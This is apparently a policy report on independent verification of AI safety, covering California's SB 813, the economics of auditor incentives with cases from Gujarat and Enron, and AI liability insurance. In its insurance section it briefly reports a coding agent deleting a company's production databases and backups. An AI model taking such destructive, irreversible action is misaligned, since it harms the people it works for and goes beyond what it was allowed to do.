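An analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" and noted that it would protect a product's users as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot sue the company or the developer. The analysis added that certified companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they found might later make any harm seem intentional.

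The Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed the bill, arguing that a company with a meaningful certificate didn't need a special defence, because courts could already consider whether it had followed good industry standards, and that a company with a poor certificate didn't deserve one. Another opponent, a coalition of technology-policy and children's groups, pointed out that the bill seemed to require the attorney general to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant was good enough.

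McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that would protect only developers, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. The presumption was weak because a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The bill then stalled in another committee for the rest of 2025.

When the bill returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. It renamed the MROs as IVOs, which a new state commission would designate. Each applicant for designation would have had to define an acceptable level of risk, propose measurable targets, and withdraw its approval from products that fell short. The Senate passed this version 31–7.

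In June, Sen. Jerry McNerney and state Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan rewrote their bills to fit together. According to McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, the commission would write voluntary safety standards for a range of industries. The standards would have had one level for complying with state law and a higher one for products that went well beyond it. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee then estimated that running the commission and writing the standards would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August, McNerney removed the commission and the standards from his bill.

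| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve verifiers | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None specified |
| Signed on 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

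The final version passed the Assembly 67–6 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate agreed to it 37–0 the same day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### What the signed law requires

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish what applicants must submit to be designated as an IVO and how it will decide whether to grant, suspend or end a designation. Applicants must describe the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from a company it is assessing if the payment does not depend on the result. It could lose its designation for reasons such as a misleading application, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

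The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Each IVO must file a yearly report on its standards, methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

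The law does not require developers to hire an IVO, or anyone to assess AI safety risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The law also gives IVOs no right to see a company's models or records, so an IVO would get access on whatever terms the company offered, as METR does now.

California also departs from Clark and Hadfield by not setting an outcome. The state will judge whether a verifier is competent and independent, much as UKAS judges a certifier, but it will not decide how safe an AI model has to be. Two IVOs could therefore test the same model against different limits and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule. The January 2026 version would have let the state revoke an IVO's designation if a product it had verified caused the kind of material harm the IVO was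 supposed to check for. The signed law has no such provision, although the agency could still treat a bad failure as a sign of incompetence.

The legal reward has almost disappeared. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit to "a standard identified under this chapter" counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The hospital's supplier could show the jury its audit, and the patient could reply that the auditors never looked at allergies. Courts could already consider such evidence, as the Consumer Attorneys had pointed out. Failing to meet one of these standards also does not by itself make a company liable.

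A company that ignores SB 813 therefore breaks no law and gives up little in court. For now, the law mainly creates a list of approved verifiers that a later law could require companies to use.

### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic supported the final version of the law, which requires little of a company that already gives METR access. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic distinguished ordinary AI audits, which examine a company's internal controls, from the work of IVOs, which would have the expertise to test an advanced model's abilities and its potential to cause a catastrophe. It called designating IVOs a "simple but important step" and added that more work was needed to make developers adopt safeguards that outside experts evaluate.

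OpenAI is not on the official list of SB 813's supporters. But the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that it backed four California bills, including one that would create a framework for independent AI safety assessments. That description fits SB 813. OpenAI announced its support while calling on Congress to set mandatory national rules for advanced AI.

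The Senate's final analysis names only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies. The consumer groups that had fought the liability shield are missing from that list, probably because the shield had gone. The alliance gave several reasons for its opposition:

- A state scheme was premature because AI assurance was still developing.
- The bill did not do enough to ensure that IVOs would be competent and credible.
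- California should rely on national and international standards and accreditation.
- The clause on lawsuits could turn voluntary audits into something that every company was expected to buy.
- Companies could manage the risks with existing tools, such as their own impact assessments.

The second objection has some merit. The agency only has to "consider" whether an applicant meets the criteria for expertise and independence, and it need not reject one that fails. The fear about lawsuits is also reasonable, because the law does not define which standards count as "identified". If the agency publishes only criteria for choosing IVOs, which it might, lawyers could argue for years about whether any "identified" standard exists.

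The third objection is weaker because the agency must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing ones and let companies reuse audits they have already paid for. Relying on companies' own impact assessments would still leave the hospital with only the seller's word for how often the agent makes severe errors.

The California Chamber of Commerce, commenting on an earlier version, worried more about cost, because small companies that sell nationwide might have to deal with several overlapping audit systems. Making participation voluntary reduces this problem, but the problem could return if large customers insisted on a California-approved verifier.

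### Verifiers inside the labs

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to finish its work on IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The order also brought forward the work on AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's companion law, which creates a register of AI auditors. The order directs the governor's own officials and expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to keep the earlier date.

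The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to state law, with advice from national experts. Newsom asked it to study whether four measures would be feasible and effective:

- Large frontier developers would have to let designated IVOs work on site and carry out regular audits and evaluations.
- Developers would have to get independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that they already file with the state.
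- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an IVO would keep checking that it worked.
- Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lost control of an AI system.

The order made none of these a requirement. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) described one proposal as having outsiders write the companies' safety plans, but the order itself mentions only verifying them. The difference matters because an IVO that wrote a plan and later checked it would be reviewing its own work.

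Newsom's office named the experts on 23 September and released their recommendations on 18 November, with a headline about "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". The recommendations would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they considered dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The Legislature would have to pass a law before companies had to comply.

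A requirement to host IVOs would restore the part of Clark and Hadfield's model that California left out. OpenAI could no longer keep assessors out entirely, as it can under its pilots. The law would still have to specify what assessors could see and publish, and what would happen if they found something dangerous. It also couldn't take effect until some IVOs existed. The agency has until at least May 2027 to publish its criteria and can designate IVOs only after that, so the requirement could hardly begin before the second half of 2027.

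### Other states and Congress

Connecticut has chosen a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs from July 2027. Five is the lower end of the range that Clark and Hadfield envisioned one government overseeing. The limit would let officials watch each verifier closely, but it could also protect the first five from better competitors. Virginia has gone no further than a study, while Illinois has made audits compulsory.

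The idea has also reached Congress, first in a draft called the Great American AI Act and then in its successor, the FRONTIER Act. Neither had become law by 18 September 2026, when Newsom's office complained that no federal law even required AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

Without a federal scheme, verifiers may have to satisfy each state separately. In the drone example, San Francisco accepted a licence from Los Angeles. SB 813 directs California's agency to align its criteria with existing standards where it can, but does not require it to recognise a verifier that Connecticut has approved. A verifier could complete both states' procedures and still find no developer in California willing to hire it.

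## Who pays the verifier, and how payment affects the verdict

SB 813 allows a verifier to charge the company it assesses as long as the fee does not depend on the result. A developer therefore cannot offer $1 million for a pass and nothing for a fail, but it can still hire a different verifier the next year.

Frontier developers have begun paying for evaluations of their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company as embedded assessors, testing its models and safeguards. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could cost it more than the evaluation work is worth.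 Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor has found that a developer's model fails. If the auditor reports this, the developer drops it with probability p, and the auditor loses future fees worth F. If the auditor passes the model anyway, somebody discovers the wrongful pass with probability q, and the auditor suffers a penalty L in fines, damages and lost business. Honesty costs pF on average and dishonesty costs qL, so an auditor that cares only about money will be honest when

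qL > pF, or equivalently L > pF/q

Suppose p is 0.6, q is 0.1 and F is $8 million, roughly the price of eight yearly audits at AAL-2. Honesty then costs $4.8 million on average, and the penalty has to exceed $48 million. Few AI evaluators could pay that much. A small firm would go bankrupt first, so raising the fine above the value of everything it owns would not deter it further.

Changing the other numbers is more promising. If checks on the auditor raise q to 0.5, the penalty only has to exceed $9.6 million. If an outside body chooses the auditor and a failing verdict has no effect on the auditor's next job, p is zero and any penalty is enough.

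The model is crude. Strictly, F should be lost profit, since an auditor that loses a client also saves the cost of the work. A reputation for leniency may attract other clients, which increases the income an auditor gives up by being honest. A large firm, however, has more business to lose in a scandal. Many auditors would also tell the truth even if it lost them money.

Unpaid evaluators face a similar problem. METR takes no fees from the developers it assesses, but it needs access to do its work, and a developer can decline to renew that access. For METR, F is the value of future access.

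The size of L depends partly on the law. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has suggested that a healthy practice of independent evaluation may require exposing auditors to liability while protecting researchers from it. fathomai points out that the law is largely unsettled on whether an evaluator that passes a dangerous system would owe anything to the people that system harms.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

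In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier factories have had to hire a private firm each year to visit three times and measure their air and water pollution.

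The auditors were probably paid too little to take all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Among factories that reported what they paid, the average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000.

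The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
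- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also visited some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

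Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, and put 73% in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. But the back-checks found 59% of the factories over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract more honest ones. Readings still bunched just below the limit more than they should have, which shows that some false reporting continued.

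Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings account for part of the estimate, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

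The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found a factory polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest audit therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties, and those were the factories that reduced their pollution.

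The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, though they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors might take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and back-checks would have less effect if an auditor still needed the factory to rehire it.

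### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors had a simpler task than AI evaluators have. Two engineers measuring the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar readings, and the law set a limit for those readings. AI evaluators often design their own tests and have no legal limit to compare the results with.

Back-checks could still catch some kinds of cheating. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the model to see whether the first team had invented results or skipped tests. The rerun would not show whether the first team had chosen easy tests, or had stopped attacking the safeguards after an hour because it did not want to find anything. To check that, the second team would have to design its own evaluation, which might cost as much as the original. Honest teams would also sometimes disagree, so a bonus for agreement could push auditors towards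 conventional tests that everyone passes.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. OpenAI named four outside assessors for its November pilots, and a draw among those without a conflict of interest would not be very random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs, as they would at a frontier developer. But longer assignments can also involve auditors more deeply in a client's interests, and the researchers cite psychologists who argue that auditors in that position cannot stay impartial, however hard they try.

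The experiment also did not settle who should fund the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. And it took place under a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas an AI developer that received an honest and damning report under today's voluntary schemes would mostly face embarrassment. Better reports might therefore not make its models much safer.

### Enron, mortgage ratings and breast implants

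Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Andersen also removed Carl Bass, one of its internal accounting experts, from its work on Enron after he objected to some of the company's bookkeeping and Enron complained about him. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated four years of profits by $586 million. Andersen's staff had shredded documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it gave up auditing public companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. The risk of losing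 the whole firm had not made Andersen's partners careful enough, presumably because they thought it unlikely.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that registers audit firms, inspects their work and fines them. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea, as Duflo and colleagues note. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although independent directors now hire them instead of managers.

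Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers of the debt instead. Before 2008, a bank that had bundled mortgages into a new security could ask several agencies what rating they would give it and hire the one that offered the best. The others earned little or nothing. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the financial crisis. Faulty statistical models were part of the cause. But research cited by Duflo and colleagues found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team handling new business, so the agency had better information than the ratings it sold reflected. The largest penalty came only in 2015, when Standard &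 Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion.

The third case had more to do with how little the certifier checked. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. At least 300,000 women received its implants. European law required an outside certifier, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which audited PIP's quality system from 1997. TÜV announced its visits in advance, which let PIP's staff hide the industrial silicone, and it did not test the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

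The breast implant maker PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV, and the case does not show that TÜV was lenient to keep its fees. But a certifier that competes for clients on price has little reason to pay for laboratory tests that the rules do not require. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, though they had to act on warning signs. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. European rules now require a surprise audit at least once every five years. The auditors who certify an AI developer under ISO/IEC 42001 are in much the same position as TÜV was, because they sample the company's records and would not normally test its product.

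### Remedies short of assignment

A ban on consulting for audited clients reduces F, because a failing verdict then puts only the audit fee at risk. It would also stop AIUC from helping clients close gaps before it tests their agents. A ban copied from accounting might not affect Accenture, whose conflict comes from using Anthropic's products and helping others adopt AI. Rules for AI assessors would need to cover their other commercial ties as well.

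Rotation also reduces F. An auditor with one year left at a client that pays $1 million a year has only $1 million to lose, so the penalty needed in the earlier example falls from $48 million to $6 million. But Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports. An auditor that must leave one factory can use its reputation for leniency to win the next. Rotation would also be expensive in AI, where a new auditor might need months to learn how a developer works.

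Disclosure leaves the auditor's incentives mostly unchanged, but it lets readers decide how much to trust the verdict. AI evaluators have also developed it further than any other remedy. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

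One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluator "simultaneously" works for the company under assessment or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points to METR's November report on Anthropic, which recorded "No" although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Scientific journals commonly ask about past ties too, and *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

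The standard also bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling that evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the work go ahead. There is no public sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Cardiologists who write treatment guidelines follow a stricter rule. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote.

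These gaps matter more because developers have made promises that depend on what "independent" means. In September 2026, leading AI companies reached an accord with the White House that calls on them to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work starts and to submit to independent quality reviews. Desai's own firm, Schellman, could probably meet such rules more easily than a small rival.

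Those quality reviews would audit the auditors, which raises q. Their value depends greatly on who does the reviewing. Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's collapse, though the review had not covered the Enron audit. The oversight board's inspectors have been much tougher. In about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, they found that the firm had signed off without enough evidence. They pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

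If developers pool their fees, they no longer pay their verifiers directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently managed fund, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling money. To qualify, assessors would need a record of red-teaming and good internal security. They would choose from approved test methods, which could change with the technology. But pooling fees is not enough if developers still pick their own assessors, because they can pick lenient ones.

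Few governments have been willing to stop companies from choosing their own verifiers. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64–35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate new mortgage-backed and similar securities. The final law required a study instead, and regulators never created the board. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

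### A clearinghouse for AI audits

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would combine several of these remedies. They make four recommendations:

- Congress would create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, through which the government would directly oversee AI auditing firms.
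- The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against clear minimum standards.
- AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the audits, which should give new auditing firms a steady source of income.
- The clearinghouse would act as a neutral go-between and assign an auditor to each audit.

Under such a system, a developer could not choose its auditor or replace it after a bad report, so p would be close to zero. The auditor's future work would depend on the clearinghouse. An auditor that lost its accreditation would lose all its business under the scheme, so L would be large even without a $48 million fine.

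Garcia and Siegel Singh want private firms, rather than a federal agency, to do the technical work of testing models, and they want Congress to preserve a federal role in overseeing those firms. They believe recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they expect partisan influence over agencies to grow. But the same influence could reach the clearinghouse. An administration that wanted lenient audits could accredit lenient auditors and assign them to the companies it favoured. Drawing auditors by lot, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would make this harder.

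Voluntary fees are the more serious weakness, because a developer can stay out if it expects to fail an audit or leave after failing one. If six developers pay equal fees, for example, and one leaves after a harsh report, the clearinghouse loses a sixth of its income. Individual auditors would have little reason to be lenient, but the clearinghouse would have a reason to prefer auditors who do not drive members away. By contrast, US law requires public companies to fund the accounting oversight board.

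The Federation of American Scientists compares its plan with independent crash testing of cars. Crash testers can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer, but AI auditors need the developer's cooperation to examine a model that is unreleased or used only by the developer's staff. A neutral clearinghouse would therefore also need some way to get access to these models.

### The dispute over developer-paid IVOs

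The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, objects to independent verification organisations for the same reason. Its AI Frontiers essay, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that under the leading proposals developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. The essay applies this criticism to Hadfield's regulatory markets, Ball's private governance, Fathom's model legislation and the bills based on them. LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risk would lose money if they underestimated it.

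The objection is stronger against some schemes than others. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. That resembles Gujarat's old system, in which every factory had to buy an audit and many wanted the most lenient one. Under SB 813, developers don't have to hire a verifier, and some of those who do will want a strict one to impress customers who know the difference. Connecticut's scheme lies in between. Participation is voluntary, but certification will help a company in court, and a company that wants only that legal benefit has no reason to pay for a stricter verifier than it needs.

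Dependence on developers may affect evaluators' stance on regulation as well as their verdicts. The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations are useless unless regulation forces somebody to act on them, and that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to side with AI companies against such regulation.

Defenders of IVOs have several answers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence, which would cost a verifier far more than one client's fees. That threat works where the government can measure results often, as in the drone example, but it is weak for rare catastrophes, where q is close to zero.

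Fathom expects the market to help, and its *Congressional Briefing* argues for a marketplace that ties assurance to real-world outcomes and rewards rigour. The Gujarat study offers a little support. It found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under the old system, but this did not prevent widespread false reporting. Rigour is most profitable for verifiers when the people who rely on a certificate can tell a strict verifier from a lax one, which the hospital in the earlier example would struggle to do.

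A third answer is to have accreditors oversee the verifiers. Fathom's newsletter acknowledges that AI assurance has no equivalent of the independence rules in financial auditing, and that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might assess. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told the newsletter that people will always perceive a loss of impartiality in "a pay-for-play business", and that accreditors exist to make everyone follow the rules. Accreditors can remove incompetent or openly corrupt verifiers. But to catch a verifier that merely avoids looking hard, they would have to repeat some of its tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, and SB 813 does not require California's agency to do this.

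Neither side has results from AI, because no state has yet approved an IVO. Connecticut could produce some once its pilot begins in July 2027. The state could let some developers choose their verifier, assign one at random to others, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work for both groups. With at most five verifiers, the comparison would be far smaller than the one in Gujarat, but it could show whether verifiers chosen by developers miss more problems than assigned ones.

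## Insurers as private overseers

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants insurers to take over checking frontier developers, because an insurer that misjudges a dangerous AI system has to pay the claims of the people the system harms, up to the limit of the policy. A verifier that passes such a system may lose clients or its licence, but it does not normally compensate those people.

### How a premium can reward safety

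Suppose the company that makes the hospital's record-summarising agent wants insurance against lawsuits. The insurer asks how the agent works, who reviews its summaries and what tests have shown. It estimates a 2% chance each year of a $50 million loss, or an average loss of $1 million a year. It adds 30% for expenses, profit and the capital it must keep in reserve, so the annual premium is $1.3 million.

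The insurer then offers to cut the premium to $650,000 if a clinician approves every summary that mentions an allergy, which would lower the chance of the loss to 1%. The company will save money if the reviews cost less than $650,000 a year. The insurer can also make the reviews a condition of the policy, check during the year that they happen, and refuse a claim if the company has broken the terms. When it pays a claim, it learns what went wrong and can change what it asks of other clients.

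This works only if the insurer can see what the company does. If it charges every vendor the same $1.3 million, the reviews earn no discount, and a company that would have been careful without insurance may stop being careful. Economists call this moral hazard. A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, helps a little. With a $5 million deductible, halving the risk would save the company $50,000 a year on average, even without a discount.

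Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurance can still make companies more careful, and that it helps most where they had too little reason to be careful without it. AI developers are in this position because they are racing one another, their rivals benefit from any safety research they publish, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them before they had paid for all the damage. Cristian Trout works at AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, but did the underlying research before joining.

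If the hospital's supplier is worth $10 million, bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount, so the reviews are worth $100,000 a year to it without insurance and $650,000 with full insurance. But the company would not choose to buy the policy, because it would be paying $1.3 million to avoid an average loss of $200,000. This is the basic argument for making insurance compulsory.

### Why catastrophes hardly affect the price

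Suppose a frontier developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its insurance covers at most $500 million.

| | Ordinary loss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 2% | 0.1% |
| Total harm | $50 million | $100 billion |
| Average harm per year | $1 million | $100 million |
| Most the insurer would pay | $50 million | $500 million |
| Insurer's average payment per year | $1 million | $500,000 |
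| Share of the harm in the premium, before loading | 100% | 0.5% |

A safeguard that halved the risk of the catastrophe would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year. But it would cut the developer's premium by only $325,000, including the 30% loading, so a developer that cared only about its premium would not spend $10 million on the safeguard.

Competition between insurers could make matters worse. An event with a 0.1% annual chance happens about once in 1,000 years, so an insurer that ignored the risk would look more profitable than a careful rival in nearly every year.

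### What AI companies can buy

AIUC sells up to $50 million of cover per customer, and Armilla, which draws on capital from the Lloyd's of London market, sells up to $25 million. These figures come from CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper by Gregory Allen that Fathom paid for. AIUC's policies cover harm such as an AI agent exposing customers' personal data or misquoting tax information, and Fortune (2025) reported that the price depends on how safe the agent is.

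Since 2018, the German insurer Munich Re has sold policies that pay out if an AI system's error rate exceeds a target agreed with the customer. Google Cloud has also arranged AI cover through Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such arrangements as exceptions.

Insurers differ in the evidence they want. AIUC requires certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, with quarterly tests. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring it, while Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

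Much of the industry knows far less than this about its customers. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and found that their answers mostly rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers replace the yearly questionnaire with repeated performance tests and simulated attacks.

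### Silent cover and exclusions

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a software company, PocketOS, in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the case to show how hard it is to tell which policy should pay. A cyber policy might cover only security breaches, and nobody had attacked PocketOS, while a liability policy might cover only harm to somebody else.

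As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to a report by Trout and colleagues. The industry calls this silent cover, and insurers charge nothing extra for it. AIUC, which led the report, profits when customers worry about gaps in their policies. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overstated for that reason.

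Insurers have begun to remove the silent cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings used by many American insurers, issued wordings that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers may choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use one.

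One very broad exclusion, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, covers any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's lawyer might end a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too, and most customers had not checked their policies. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, a loss may fall outside all of them.

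Allen argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". That is true where a customer or lender requires proof of insurance, but less true of the frontier developers. OpenAI has kept operating with reportedly no more than $300 million of cover for AI risks, far less than the claims against it. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

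An exclusion leaves the company to pay for an accident itself, which gives it a reason to be careful if it can afford the loss. But the insurer will then not inspect the company's AI, and the company may be unable to pay the people it harms.

### Boilers, reactors and computer networks

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,000 people died. Its engineers inspected each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards. An owner who ignored their advice could lose the policy. The engineers could look for corrosion and cracks, and a boiler in good condition would probably stay that way for a few months.

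The company could inspect only the boilers of owners who wanted insurance. By a commonly quoted estimate, American boilers were still exploding more than 1,000 times a year around 1910. Massachusetts introduced compulsory rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and other states later adopted a national engineering code. Explosions became much rarer, but steel and boiler designs also improved in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the insurers' inspections contributed.

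Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring catastrophes. In 1957, American insurers, even by pooling their capital, could offer only $60 million of coverage per plant. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million from the government and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Today private insurers cover the first $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any further costs. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost the liability insurers about $71 million, well within their limit, but Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion.

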